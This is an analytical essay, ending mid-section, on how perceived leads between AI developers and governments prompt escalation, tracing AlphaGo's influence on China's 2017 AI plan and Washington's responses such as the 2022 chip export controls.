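# Perceived-lead signals and escalation between AI developers

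## What counts as a perceived lead, and how to tell whether it triggered anything

Since 2016, companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence have sped up on several occasions because they believed a rival was ahead. A *perceived lead* is the belief, true or not, that a rival is ahead or soon will be. People infer it from *lead signals*, which are events or information that seem to reveal a rival's position, such as a demonstration, research paper, product launch, national plan or rumour. *Escalation* is a change of conduct that speeds up development or release, raises spending, reduces caution or hinders the rival. The *leader* is the party ahead in capability and the *laggard* is the party behind, and either can be wrong about which one it is. The best-known alarms came after the program AlphaGo beat a champion of the board game Go in 2016 and after the chatbot ChatGPT launched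 in 2022.

Commentators often call such an event a *Sputnik moment*, a rival's public success that shocks a country into a large effort. The name comes from the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. According to NASA's *65 Years Ago*, the launch "and the implied Soviet superiority in missile technology" galvanised the United States. Congress opened hearings in November, and in July 1958 President Eisenhower signed the law that created the space agency. The Soviet Union had reached orbit first, but historians have since judged that the United States was not appreciably behind in missile technology. Eisenhower had secret reconnaissance suggesting this but could not discuss it.

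In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft has been its chief corporate backer. Google owns DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose cheap R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. The US government restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

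All of these companies build, or try to build, *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Outsiders compare the models mainly by *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best downloadable Chinese models trail them by some months. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so *deployed capability* (what a developer's released models can do) understates *internal capability* (what its unreleased ones can do).

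### From signal to response

Suppose two labs, Alder and Birch, have models that are about equally good. In January Alder publishes a record score on a hard mathematics benchmark, which its engineers achieved by spending the autumn tuning a model for that one test. Birch's managers can't see this and guess that Alder has a six-month lead. They could wait, spend more, or hire away the people behind the result, but they decide to release their next model in April instead of June by dropping two months of safety testing. Alder's managers see the April release, conclude that Birch works much faster than they had thought, and bring forward their own next training run. Alder is now reacting to Birch's reaction, and by May both labs are hurrying even though neither had a lead in January.

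The chain can break anywhere along the way. Birch's managers might miss the score, or shrug at it, or believe in the six-month lead and still decide that hurrying costs too much. The economist Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, turns that last decision into arithmetic. In Ding's model one lab warns the public about a dangerous capability, and a rival then chooses between its planned pace and a faster one. Hurrying brings the rival a gain *v*H if the other lab has reached an advanced stage, and a smaller gain *v*L if it has not. It costs *c*, plus an extra *h* because the warning has confirmed that rushing is risky. The rival speeds up only if it puts the probability that the other lab is advanced at or above

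*u* = (*c* + *h* − *v*L) / (*v*H − *v*L).

Suppose hurrying is worth 10 to Birch if Alder is advanced and 2 if it isn't, and costs 6 in total. Then *u* is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 50%. If hurrying is worth only 7 when Alder is advanced, *u* rises to 80%. A manager who thinks there is a 60% chance that Alder is advanced should hurry in the first case and stay on schedule in the second, with the same belief about Alder. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead is out of reach, news of it discourages the laggard instead.

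Ding's choice of a safety warning shows that a developer can signal a lead without boasting. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model while defenders patched them. Anyone who read the warning also learned that Anthropic had a model that could find such vulnerabilities.

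### What a rival can misread

*War and Misperception*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988), uses "misperception" broadly, to cover wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. In a technology race, it helps to specify what people are wrong about. Birch's managers need to judge Alder's present position, its speed, its aims, and what being first is worth. They can get any one of these wrong while getting the other three right.

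A rival's current position is hard to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Rivals also mostly see only the models a developer has released. Birch's managers might therefore know how fast Alder improves, what it wants and what the prize is, and still underestimate its position by months because its best model is unreleased. A flattering benchmark score could lead them to overestimate it instead.

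Two labs can be level today while one is moving twice as fast. Studies from the 1950s reported that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists a year as the United States, which could have been accurate whichever country had the better missiles. Outsiders tend to judge an AI lab's speed by its release dates, which the lab chooses. A lab that holds back a model for six months and then releases two in quick succession looks as though it has suddenly accelerated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that might agree to slow down together, and it includes this kind of delay. In its model, the longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

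A rival's aims matter too, because it may be close behind and moving quickly toward something else. Much American talk assumes that China is trying to be first to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues doubt it, since China is not obviously talking or behaving that way, "at any rate in public". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gave reasons to doubt that there was a real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, because governments were putting little money into the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and developers published many frontier models for anyone to download. That is decent evidence about 2025 but weaker evidence about intentions, which a government can hide or change.

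There is some reason to expect errors about other states' aims to lean toward alarm. Two of the hypotheses in Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception*, as summarised in the notes at adambrown.info, are that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and others' behaviour as more centralised and coordinated than it is. An American official with both tendencies would read a Chinese start-up's product launch as a move by Beijing. Such a mistaken belief can also become true. Rendall and colleagues worry that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start once the story of a race takes hold.

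The value of being first is the hardest thing to check, because nobody has yet been first to the largest prizes. Some writers think that the country that reaches superintelligence first could dominate all others, which the literature calls a *decisive strategic advantage*. Against this, Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise nuclear deterrents, and other analysts who think that espionage would soon erase any advantage. The value of being first affects what a sensible government does. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a smaller winner's advantage makes it easier for a mutual pause to hold, while certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages racing. Two governments could agree about who is ahead, how fast everyone is moving and what everyone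 wants, and still disagree about what being first is worth. Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Birch's managers may be right about Alder's six-month lead but wrong to think that customers won't switch back once Birch catches up.

### Trigger, accelerant or pretext

A signal that precedes a response may be a trigger, an accelerant or a pretext. It was a *trigger* if the response would not have happened without it, and an *accelerant* if the response would have come later or been smaller. It was a *pretext* if the response would have happened anyway and the signal served only as a justification. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the signal, so researchers must rely on indirect tests. One American law from 1958 shows how much these tests can establish.

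The National Defense Education Act, which put federal money into science, mathematics and language teaching, is a standard example of what Sputnik triggered. Stewart McClure, then chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, described the law's origins to the Senate Historical Office about 25 years later. Supporters of federal aid to schools had been stuck for years because opponents used race, religion and fears of socialism to block each bill. McClure wrote a memo telling the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, that Sputnik gave supporters an opportunity. The staff gathered proposals, had a bill by January, and got it through.

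A response has to come after people learn of the signal, and here it did, but even in this famous case the sources give different dates for the memo. STS Infrastructures' *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* reproduces a Senate history page that dates it to the day Sputnik first orbited. McClure remembered that Hill acted on the memo the next morning and that the staff had its list of proposals by mid-December, "three or four weeks later", which suggests the memo was written in the second half of November.

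Timing is better evidence of a trigger when compared with how long the response takes to prepare. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a prominent index. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and retook the top spot. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so Kimi K3 may have affected the release date but cannot have caused Anthropic to develop the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports speculation that American labs keep a reserve of finished models for such occasions, but adds that "no public evidence confirms it". A small research effort, however, can start within days. Ding notes that OpenAI reported launching a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing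 rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. A trigger is much more plausible in that case because the effort could have been started after the rumours.

Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories because their writers did not yet know how things would turn out. McClure's memo survives, and so do earlier ones. When he looked back through them, he found that the committee had been hearing about Soviet scientific education since at least 1955 or 1956, and he told the interviewer that "it was not a new concept."

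Some plans predate the signal. The Senate had passed education bills in each of the three previous Congresses, and every one had died in the House. The wish to spend the money therefore did not come from Sputnik, which was only a pretext for it. But after three failures, with the old objections intact, it is hard to see what else would have moved the House to pass the law in 1958. McClure called Sputnik "this opportunity which would never come again". It at least accelerated the vote and quite possibly triggered it, so whether Sputnik counts as a trigger depends on whether one asks about the wish to spend or the passage of the law.

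The same test weakens some claims that one AI developer reacted to another. OpenAI had been running a programme since February that gives vetted users access to its cybersecurity tools, so the programme's expansion shortly after Anthropic's April 2026 warning may not have been a reaction. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule.

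Finally, one can ask who gained from the story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how policymakers and industry leaders, above all in the United States but also in China, invoke an arms race to resist regulation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the argument that the US–China race began as a fiction, and that many of its promoters profit from it through investment and looser rules. Such gains are a reason to examine a story more closely, but they don't settle whether it is true. McClure's side gained enormously from Sputnik, and the satellite was real. The *Doctrines* paper also quotes a report that President Biden's senior advisers kept returning to China in background conversations, whatever they said in public. That looks more like sincere belief than salesmanship, though officials also shape what they tell reporters on background to some extent.

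### What the record leaves out

All these tests rely on recorded cases, which are a skewed sample. If Birch's managers read Alder's score, hold a tense meeting and carry on as before, no journalist hears of it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a general pattern in which one company's breakthrough announcement pressures others to release quickly, which often cuts into planned safety tests. Measuring how general this pattern is would require counting the announcements that drew no response, and nobody has kept a list of those.

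People who explain their decisions have reasons to shade the account. A company can cite a rival to justify a rushed launch, or deny that the rival mattered in order to look confident. OpenAI itself is the source for the timing of its Navier–Stokes effort. Its chief executive, who dismissed Anthropic's April warning as "fear-based marketing", had a competitor's stake in how people took the warning. Participants also compete for credit. McClure said he invented the "God-awful title" of the education act, but the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits the renaming to Hill and the bill's coauthor in the House, Carl Elliott. Press accounts have their own bias. Newspapers in 1957 described a nation in shock, but the pollster Samuel Lubell asked people and found no evidence of public panic.

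Some signals never become public. In Ding's model, a lab with a valuable lead loses the most when a rival speeds up, so it has the strongest reason to keep a dangerous finding to itself. Public warnings then come disproportionately from labs with less of a lead to protect.

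## Public demonstrations, and AlphaGo's effect on China

Public demonstrations are the lead signals whose dates are easiest to establish, because everyone sees them on the same day. Researchers can then compare those dates with the dates of later decisions. The standard example in AI is AlphaGo, which won two matches of the board game Go, in 2016 and 2017. In July 2017 China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many accounts attribute the plan to the matches.

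### The matches

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround each other's stones. The game has more possible positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can search them all. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan Yunhe, 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with this. It used two neural networks, a policy network to suggest promising moves and a value network to estimate who was winning. Monte Carlo tree search then explored the most likely continuations. The program improved by playing against itself.

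In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who then had the second-most international titles, and won four to one. In May 2017 it played three games in China against Ke Jie, the world's top player, and won them all. In 2014, according to Quartz, people had expected such a result to take another decade.

Go began in China more than 2,500 years ago, and Chinese scholars counted it among the four arts an educated person had to master. The investor Kai-Fu Lee wrote in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers, or about one person in five. Most Americans barely noticed it. Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's loss, as Axios reported in *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), so the Chinese public had less chance to watch it. Jeffrey Ding, in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), thinks the government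 may have been protecting national pride. Any shock ordinary viewers felt probably came from Lee Sedol's match.

### Where the Sputnik comparison comes from

Kai-Fu Lee writes that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight when Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, and that the matches became the country's Sputnik moment. He notes that the government issued its AI plan less than two months after Ke Jie's last game against AlphaGo, but concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

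The other testimony comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI and whom The New York Times interviewed in July 2017 but did not name. Retellings of what they said vary a good deal. In Quartz's summary, the Go defeats "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) said the games had "galvanized the country's politicians". Jeffrey Ding wrote that the professors described an event that prompted "immediate reconsideration" of AI strategy among officials. *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) mentions two "government insiders" and cites Kai-Fu Lee's book as its source. A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations omitted the professors and stated as fact that AlphaGo taught China that AI would decide future economic and military power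 and that the West was ahead. Half a dozen appearances of the claim may well rest on one newspaper interview and one investor's book.

These witnesses had something to gain. The professors worked in a field the government was about to fund, and Kai-Fu Lee's fund does better if people believe a whole country has mobilised behind AI. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang, and found that international capital and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in converging ways, so a phrase that suits both will spread easily. Still, the professors had helped with the plan and spoke when it was days old, which makes them better placed than most. Their accounts are decent evidence that AlphaGo impressed some officials, but they can't establish when work on the plan began.

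### Six weeks or sixteen months

Officials had been drafting China's national AI plan since at least March 2017, so it did not begin as a response to Ke Jie's last loss to AlphaGo on 27 May, the date a Star Tribune review of Kai-Fu Lee's book gives for the Sputnik moment. On 12 March, the South China Morning Post reported in *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017) that the science minister, Wan Gang, expected to release the plan soon after that month's session of the legislature. The match began more than two months later. The State Council, China's cabinet, finished the plan on 8 July, six weeks after Ke's last game, and released it on 20 July. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, told a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing that several hundred experts had taken part in the research and drafting. The plan appeared about four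 months later than Wan had suggested, so the match doesn't seem to have hurried it.

The timing fits the Lee Sedol match better. Li Meng traced the plan to July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and other members of the national academies proposed a major state programme on AI. Li said the leadership quickly adopted the idea and decided to write a plan. Formal drafting therefore began at least four months after Lee Sedol lost, so AlphaGo could have prompted it.

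But Li also said that the drafters built on a great deal of research the academy had already organised, and he gave no date for that research. The academy's project was called *Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China*, and Pan, who used "AI 2.0" to mean a new stage of the field, later published a book of its results. Only one weak clue suggests that the work began before AlphaGo. In 2020 a group that included many people who had worked on the plan published a paper about it, and Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) gives the plan's span as 2015–2030, although the State Council issued the plan in 2017. The 2015 date might mean that work began then, but someone might equally have chosen it to make the span a round fifteen years.

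AlphaGo has a small part in Pan's 2016 article, which he wrote in July or later, since it cites a report from that month. Pan argued that AI had failed in the past when it did not suit its "information environment". One of his examples is Japan's fifth-generation computer project, which spent $850 million over ten years without solving its main technical problems. He thought that by 2016 phones, sensors and large stores of data had changed that environment so much that a new stage had begun. He mentions AlphaGo as a breakthrough that raised expectations and as an example of turning data into knowledge. He based his case for Chinese action largely on domestic demand, noting, for instance, that more than 330 Chinese cities were building "intelligent city" systems and that sales of industrial robots had risen by 54% in 2014.

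Pan repeated the research agenda in a journal issue of early 2017, *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, months before Ke Jie's match. His *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2018) summarised the government's plan, whose topics in basic theory had already appeared in his own articles. These topics included big data intelligence and cross-media computing, which combines text, images, sound and video. The academy had supplied much of the plan's technical content before the match.

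The Chinese government was already promoting AI in July 2015, when the State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines called for developing AI industries. The 13th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2016 to set national priorities through 2020, listed AI among six critical areas for emerging industries. Officials had almost certainly settled that list before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo that month. At the legislature's session that March, the heads of the search company Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek were already calling for AI to become a national strategy. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the government had consciously tried to develop AI before the "Sputnik moment", but had treated it as one technology among many. They think AlphaGo's victory contributed to the sharper focus that followed.

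An earlier document makes the 2017 plan look less like a sudden change. In May 2016, four agencies issued an *"Internet Plus" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action Implementation Plan* to carry out the 2015 guidelines. It aimed to bring China's AI technology and industry in step with the rest of the world by 2018. The 2017 plan set much the same goal for 2020, so after AlphaGo the government postponed its deadline for catching up by about two years. The striking new element in 2017 was the aim of being first by 2030.

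AI became a priority for the Chinese state quickly, but not immediately. On 22 July 2016 the State Council Information Office (2016) briefed reporters on a five-year plan for science and innovation that the cabinet had approved that week. That month the government named fifteen "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding, and AI was not one of them. It became the sixteenth in February 2017. If officials had reassessed AI immediately after AlphaGo's match in March 2016, it might have been on the July list, although such lists take a long time to negotiate. Adding a project seven months after announcing the list suggests that someone senior had changed their mind.

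A second American signal came in October 2016, when the Obama White House published the first of three reports on AI. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu jumped, though the year's biggest jump had come right after AlphaGo's victory. Jeffrey Ding cites analysts who noticed similarities between the three reports and China's plan and inferred that the plan's drafters knew the reports well. The reports came three months too late to explain the decision to write a plan, but early enough to influence its contents. Ding cautions that analysts, himself included, are prone to "mirror-imaging", the assumption that other people interpret events as they would themselves.

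### What the planners wrote

The plan's three stages, as they appear in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), combine a place in the world with a value for the industry.

| Year | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications achieve a world-leading level" | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
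| 2030 | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

Jeffrey Ding calculated that the first target meant tenfold growth in three years, since market researchers expected China's core AI industry to produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. The 2025 goal was loose enough to be hard to miss. In March 2026 Pan Jiaofeng, who heads a policy institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a state newspaper that China was in the top ranks of AI development and ahead in some areas (Ouyang and Zhang, *NPC deputy Pan Jiaofeng*, 2026).

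In 2017, the planners ranked China second in the world for published papers and patented inventions and claimed a lead in voice and visual recognition. They also admitted an overall gap with developed countries. They wrote that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, as well as high-end chips, and that its supply of top researchers was "far from meeting demand".

China correctly believed that it trailed the United States in AI, and outsiders agreed. Jeffrey Ding's index, which combined measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. Ding called it a first-cut estimate, but China was ahead only on data, and data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the two countries to score equally.

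The State Council did not mention Go in the opening pages of the plan, where it gave its reasons. It wrote that the major developed countries were making AI a central strategy and trying to "seize the initiative", and that China must do the same to protect its security. Li Meng told reporters that President Xi Jinping had repeatedly called for China to get ahead in the field before others did. The State Council also gave domestic reasons: slower economic growth, an ageing population, environmental limits and the wish to maintain "social stability". In March Wan Gang had given a similar range of reasons, from the economy and social welfare to national security. The omission of Go proves little, since few governments would admit that a board game had alarmed them. The remarks about other countries' strategies are more useful because they show officials inferring a rival's position from its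 plans.

The analysts who translated the document paid more attention to Chinese politics. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared it to a list for Santa and placed it in a long tradition of using science to solve development problems. His coauthors Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the Ministry of Science and Technology behind it, which was losing influence and had linked AI to nearly every other programme it ran. Jeffrey Ding's comparison of documents fits their suspicion. The 2016 three-year plan had shared responsibility for AI among four agencies, while the 2017 plan put a new office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three. AlphaGo may have given the ministry's officials the kind of opportunity that Sputnik gave McClure.

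### Companies that were already moving

Even if AlphaGo prompted the plan, the plan may have contributed little to China's AI boom. Triolo and Scott argue in *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration* that companies led and the government followed. Four of China's best-known AI start-ups, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and Malong, had opened by 2014, two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Several leading start-ups grew out of multinational companies' research labs in China, and their engineers published in English like the rest of the field. Triolo and Scott concede that the government is also a customer, especially for security systems, but think the best companies would have done well without its help.

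New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) describes how the Chinese government named a "National Team" of four companies in November 2017 and gave each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba smart cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. All four were already working in those fields, and officials seemed keen to take credit for their work.

Kai-Fu Lee tends toward the opposite view. He reports that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's venture funding for AI in 2017 and describes this as a response to the plan. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, so it can't account for all of the money. Lee also writes that some founders were "simply rebranding their companies to catch the AI wave". These founders were using the AI fever as a pretext, though on a small scale.

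The state still played a meaningful role. Jeffrey Ding counted more than $1 billion of government investment in Chinese start-ups, with AI and healthcare becoming the priorities in 2016 and 2017. But the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund about a month before the State Council published its national plan. Roberts and colleagues describe that plan as a "wish list" from which companies and local governments could choose, and many of those choices had been made years earlier.

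### An accelerant

Ke Jie's defeat did not trigger China's national AI plan, and Lee Sedol's defeat seems to have sped the plan up rather than triggered it. The best reason to think so is that the United States and Canada released national AI strategies without having suffered a Go defeat. Scholars at Tencent's research institute and a government institute wrote, in a book translated by Jeffrey Ding, that China had followed those two countries. China also already had AI in its Five-Year Plan, companies asking for a national strategy, and an academy full of engineers who wanted one. It would very likely have released some kind of plan by the end of the decade anyway.

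The events of spring 2016 plausibly raised AI's rank among China's state priorities. Within a year AI went from one item on a list to a megaproject with its own national plan on the way. The two professors' testimony and the four-month interval before the academicians' proposal both support that reading. Lee Sedol's match would look more like a pretext if an academy draft from 2015 already included a proposal for a separate national programme, and more like a trigger if a leadership memo from spring 2016 cited it.

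The People's Liberation Army reacted faster. AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol triggered at least one small event, an April 2016 workshop where military thinkers discussed what the match meant for command and decision-making. But Jeffrey Ding notes that the army had already begun to put more money into AI after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in 2014, which sought to keep America's military edge through new technology.

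Chinese observers were right to see the AlphaGo match as important, because it demonstrated a general technology. AlphaGo ran on deep learning, which companies were already using to recognise faces, understand speech and approve loans. IBM's Deep Blue, by contrast, had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 with custom hardware and rules that human players helped to write, and as Kai-Fu Lee points out, that method was of little use outside narrow problems.

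They were less accurate about how fast the technology would advance and by what route. Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, a forecast that already looks much too cautious. His five research themes did not include large general-purpose language models, which produced the next major shock, although the State Council did list natural language understanding as a research task. The officers at the April workshop were reasoning from a game in which both sides see the whole board and the rules never change, which is not true of war.

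They also seem to have misjudged American aims. The scholars in Jeffrey Ding's translation said the United States had a "comprehensive, strategic layout" for defending its lead. Yet AlphaGo came from a private company, and the administration that wrote the three White House reports had left office six months before China published its plan. Jervis warned against this error of seeing more central direction in another state than it has. Axios made the same error about China when it headlined its story on the plan "China declares AI war with U.S.," even though Chinese companies and cities had anticipated much of the plan.

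## National plans, and how Washington read China's

In its July 2017 AI plan, China's State Council admitted that the country trailed and promised that it would lead by 2030, but Americans mostly remembered the promise. A plan is an odd lead signal because it shows rivals what a government wants but very little about what it can do. Still, over the next five years, Americans who wanted more money for military AI or tighter controls on chip technology cited China's ambitions as their reason.

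### The first readings

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing to China from the publication of China's plan. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Late in 2017 the analyst Gregory Allen, in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, called China's ambitions the first credible threat to American technological supremacy since the Soviet Union. He was building on a speech in which Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, told security officials that they were crazy to underrate the Chinese.

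Allen wrote that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, but the State Council's target date was 2030. As evidence of progress, he noted that Chinese programmers were winning international machine-learning competitions and that Baidu had built a speech recogniser that outperformed people a year before any Western firm did. Beijing had announced no budget, so he could only point by analogy to its 2014 semiconductor plan, which ended up with $150 billion over ten years. He also conceded that China "overall remains behind the United States and its allies", as the State Council itself had written.

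At first the alarm did not lead to more funding. Allen complained that the Trump administration's latest budget cut the National Science Foundation's AI funding by 10%. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the administration dropped the Obama White House's broader work on AI policy to concentrate on military AI and cybersecurity.

Allen then made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), he reported that American commentary differed greatly from what he had come to believe were the facts. Some of his findings supported the alarm. Chinese leaders thought they had already met the plan's 2020 goal, and a Tsinghua University study that ranked China first in AI papers, patents and venture investment described a race of "two giants".

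The same study counted 977 top AI researchers in China and 5,518 in the United States. None of the most popular software frameworks for building AI came from China. No Chinese company was a major maker of advanced graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most models, and China's best chip factories were just introducing a manufacturing process that Intel and Samsung had reached in 2014. By early 2019, then, anyone in Washington could read that China led on quantity but lagged on the inputs that were hardest to replace.

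### The commission and the Pentagon's budget

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise it. In 2021 the commission warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." Of these three, only progress bears directly on who was ahead, and the progress that had most recently startled researchers was American. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and some of its staff had been so alarmed by the company's pace that they left to found Anthropic.

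The commissioners asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders, some of whose firms stood to gain from such spending.

The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That large increase was still less than half of the one the commissioners wanted, and it is hard to say how much of it was due to China. The Pentagon had been looking to new technology to keep its edge since 2014, and ChatGPT arrived in the middle of the period. Fear of China probably sped up the increase, and it was certainly used as a sales argument. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Its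 chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Allen had noted in 2019 that Beijing didn't disclose its total AI spending. He estimated it at tens of billions of dollars, partly because at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, though that money had not necessarily been spent.

### The chip controls of October 2022

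In October 2022 the Biden administration sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. ChatGPT came out a month later, so excitement about it cannot have prompted the controls. Transformer, relying on WIRED's reporting, traces them to a handful of people who had passed through the same institutions. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had come to the White House from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank.

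In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo, one of the analysts who had translated the 2017 plan, describes how officials' thinking changed. In 2021 and 2022 they worried that anyone might misuse advanced AI. Their worry then narrowed to China, which might misuse AI and might also reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it. Officials could worry about this without believing that China was ahead, as long as they believed that it could reach AGI first and that doing so would be decisive.

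American officials feared that China would take the lead in the future, but they knew it was behind at the time, and their chip controls depended on that. Such controls can only hurt a country that can't make the chips. Washington had seen this in 2018, when American export restrictions quickly took the Chinese telecoms maker ZTE from profit to the edge of bankruptcy. The controls are therefore poor evidence that American officials thought they were losing.

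How much AGI mattered in 2022 is uncertain, because most of the testimony came later. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's advisers cared above all about beating China, and Transformer itself says that AGI talk spread among senior officials after ChatGPT. It seems likely that a few well-placed people held the idea early and that the rest of the administration adopted it once the policy was already in place. The 2017 plan was probably not necessary for any of this. Officials who feared that an authoritarian government would get powerful AI first would have focused on China even if its cabinet had not published a target date.

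### How Beijing read the controls

Chinese officials had drawn their own lesson from ZTE years before. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands". The next month Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told senior legislators that the ZTE ban was a disaster China must not repeat, and that the country had to stop depending on imported high-end chips and basic software. Allen saw new urgency in these remarks but no new policy, because *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan from 2015, already aimed for Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 80% of the chips the country used by 2030.

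The 2022 controls therefore confirmed what Beijing already believed and accelerated an existing drive for self-sufficiency. The size of the effect is disputed. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, credits the controls with speeding up Chinese chip design and forcing the efficiency that made DeepSeek famous. Graylin spent 35 years building American companies' technology businesses in China, and such companies lose sales because of export controls, but he also concedes that the restrictions hurt Chinese chipmakers in the near term and that their products are still one to two generations behind. Phenomenal World (2025) makes the weaker claim that the chance that the controls encouraged innovation in China is no lower than the chance that they held it back.

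Beijing's actions are easier to establish than its reasoning. In the summer of 2025, the government summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia to explain suspected hidden functions in its chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. UTS (2025) thought that whether they existed mattered less than the message to Chinese buyers to expect bans and a harder push for domestic chips. Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip. The Chinese government responded by requiring companies to seek approval before buying any, and remarks by the American commerce secretary in 2026 suggested that none had been sold. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the exchange of controls and countermeasures as a "snowball effect", in which each side's precautions give the other a reason to take more.

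Chinese readers have misjudged American intentions too. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often talks with officials, writes that the American strategic community had agreed by 2015 that AI and 5G would decide its competition with China. But the American alarm began in 2017, and in 2019 Allen was still trying to get Washington to read Chinese documents properly. Di assumes planning that had not happened, much as American commentators did when they read China's 2017 plan.

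American plans also work as signals. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", and it came out as researchers were gathering in Shanghai for a large AI conference. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America who was there, told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

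### People with something to sell

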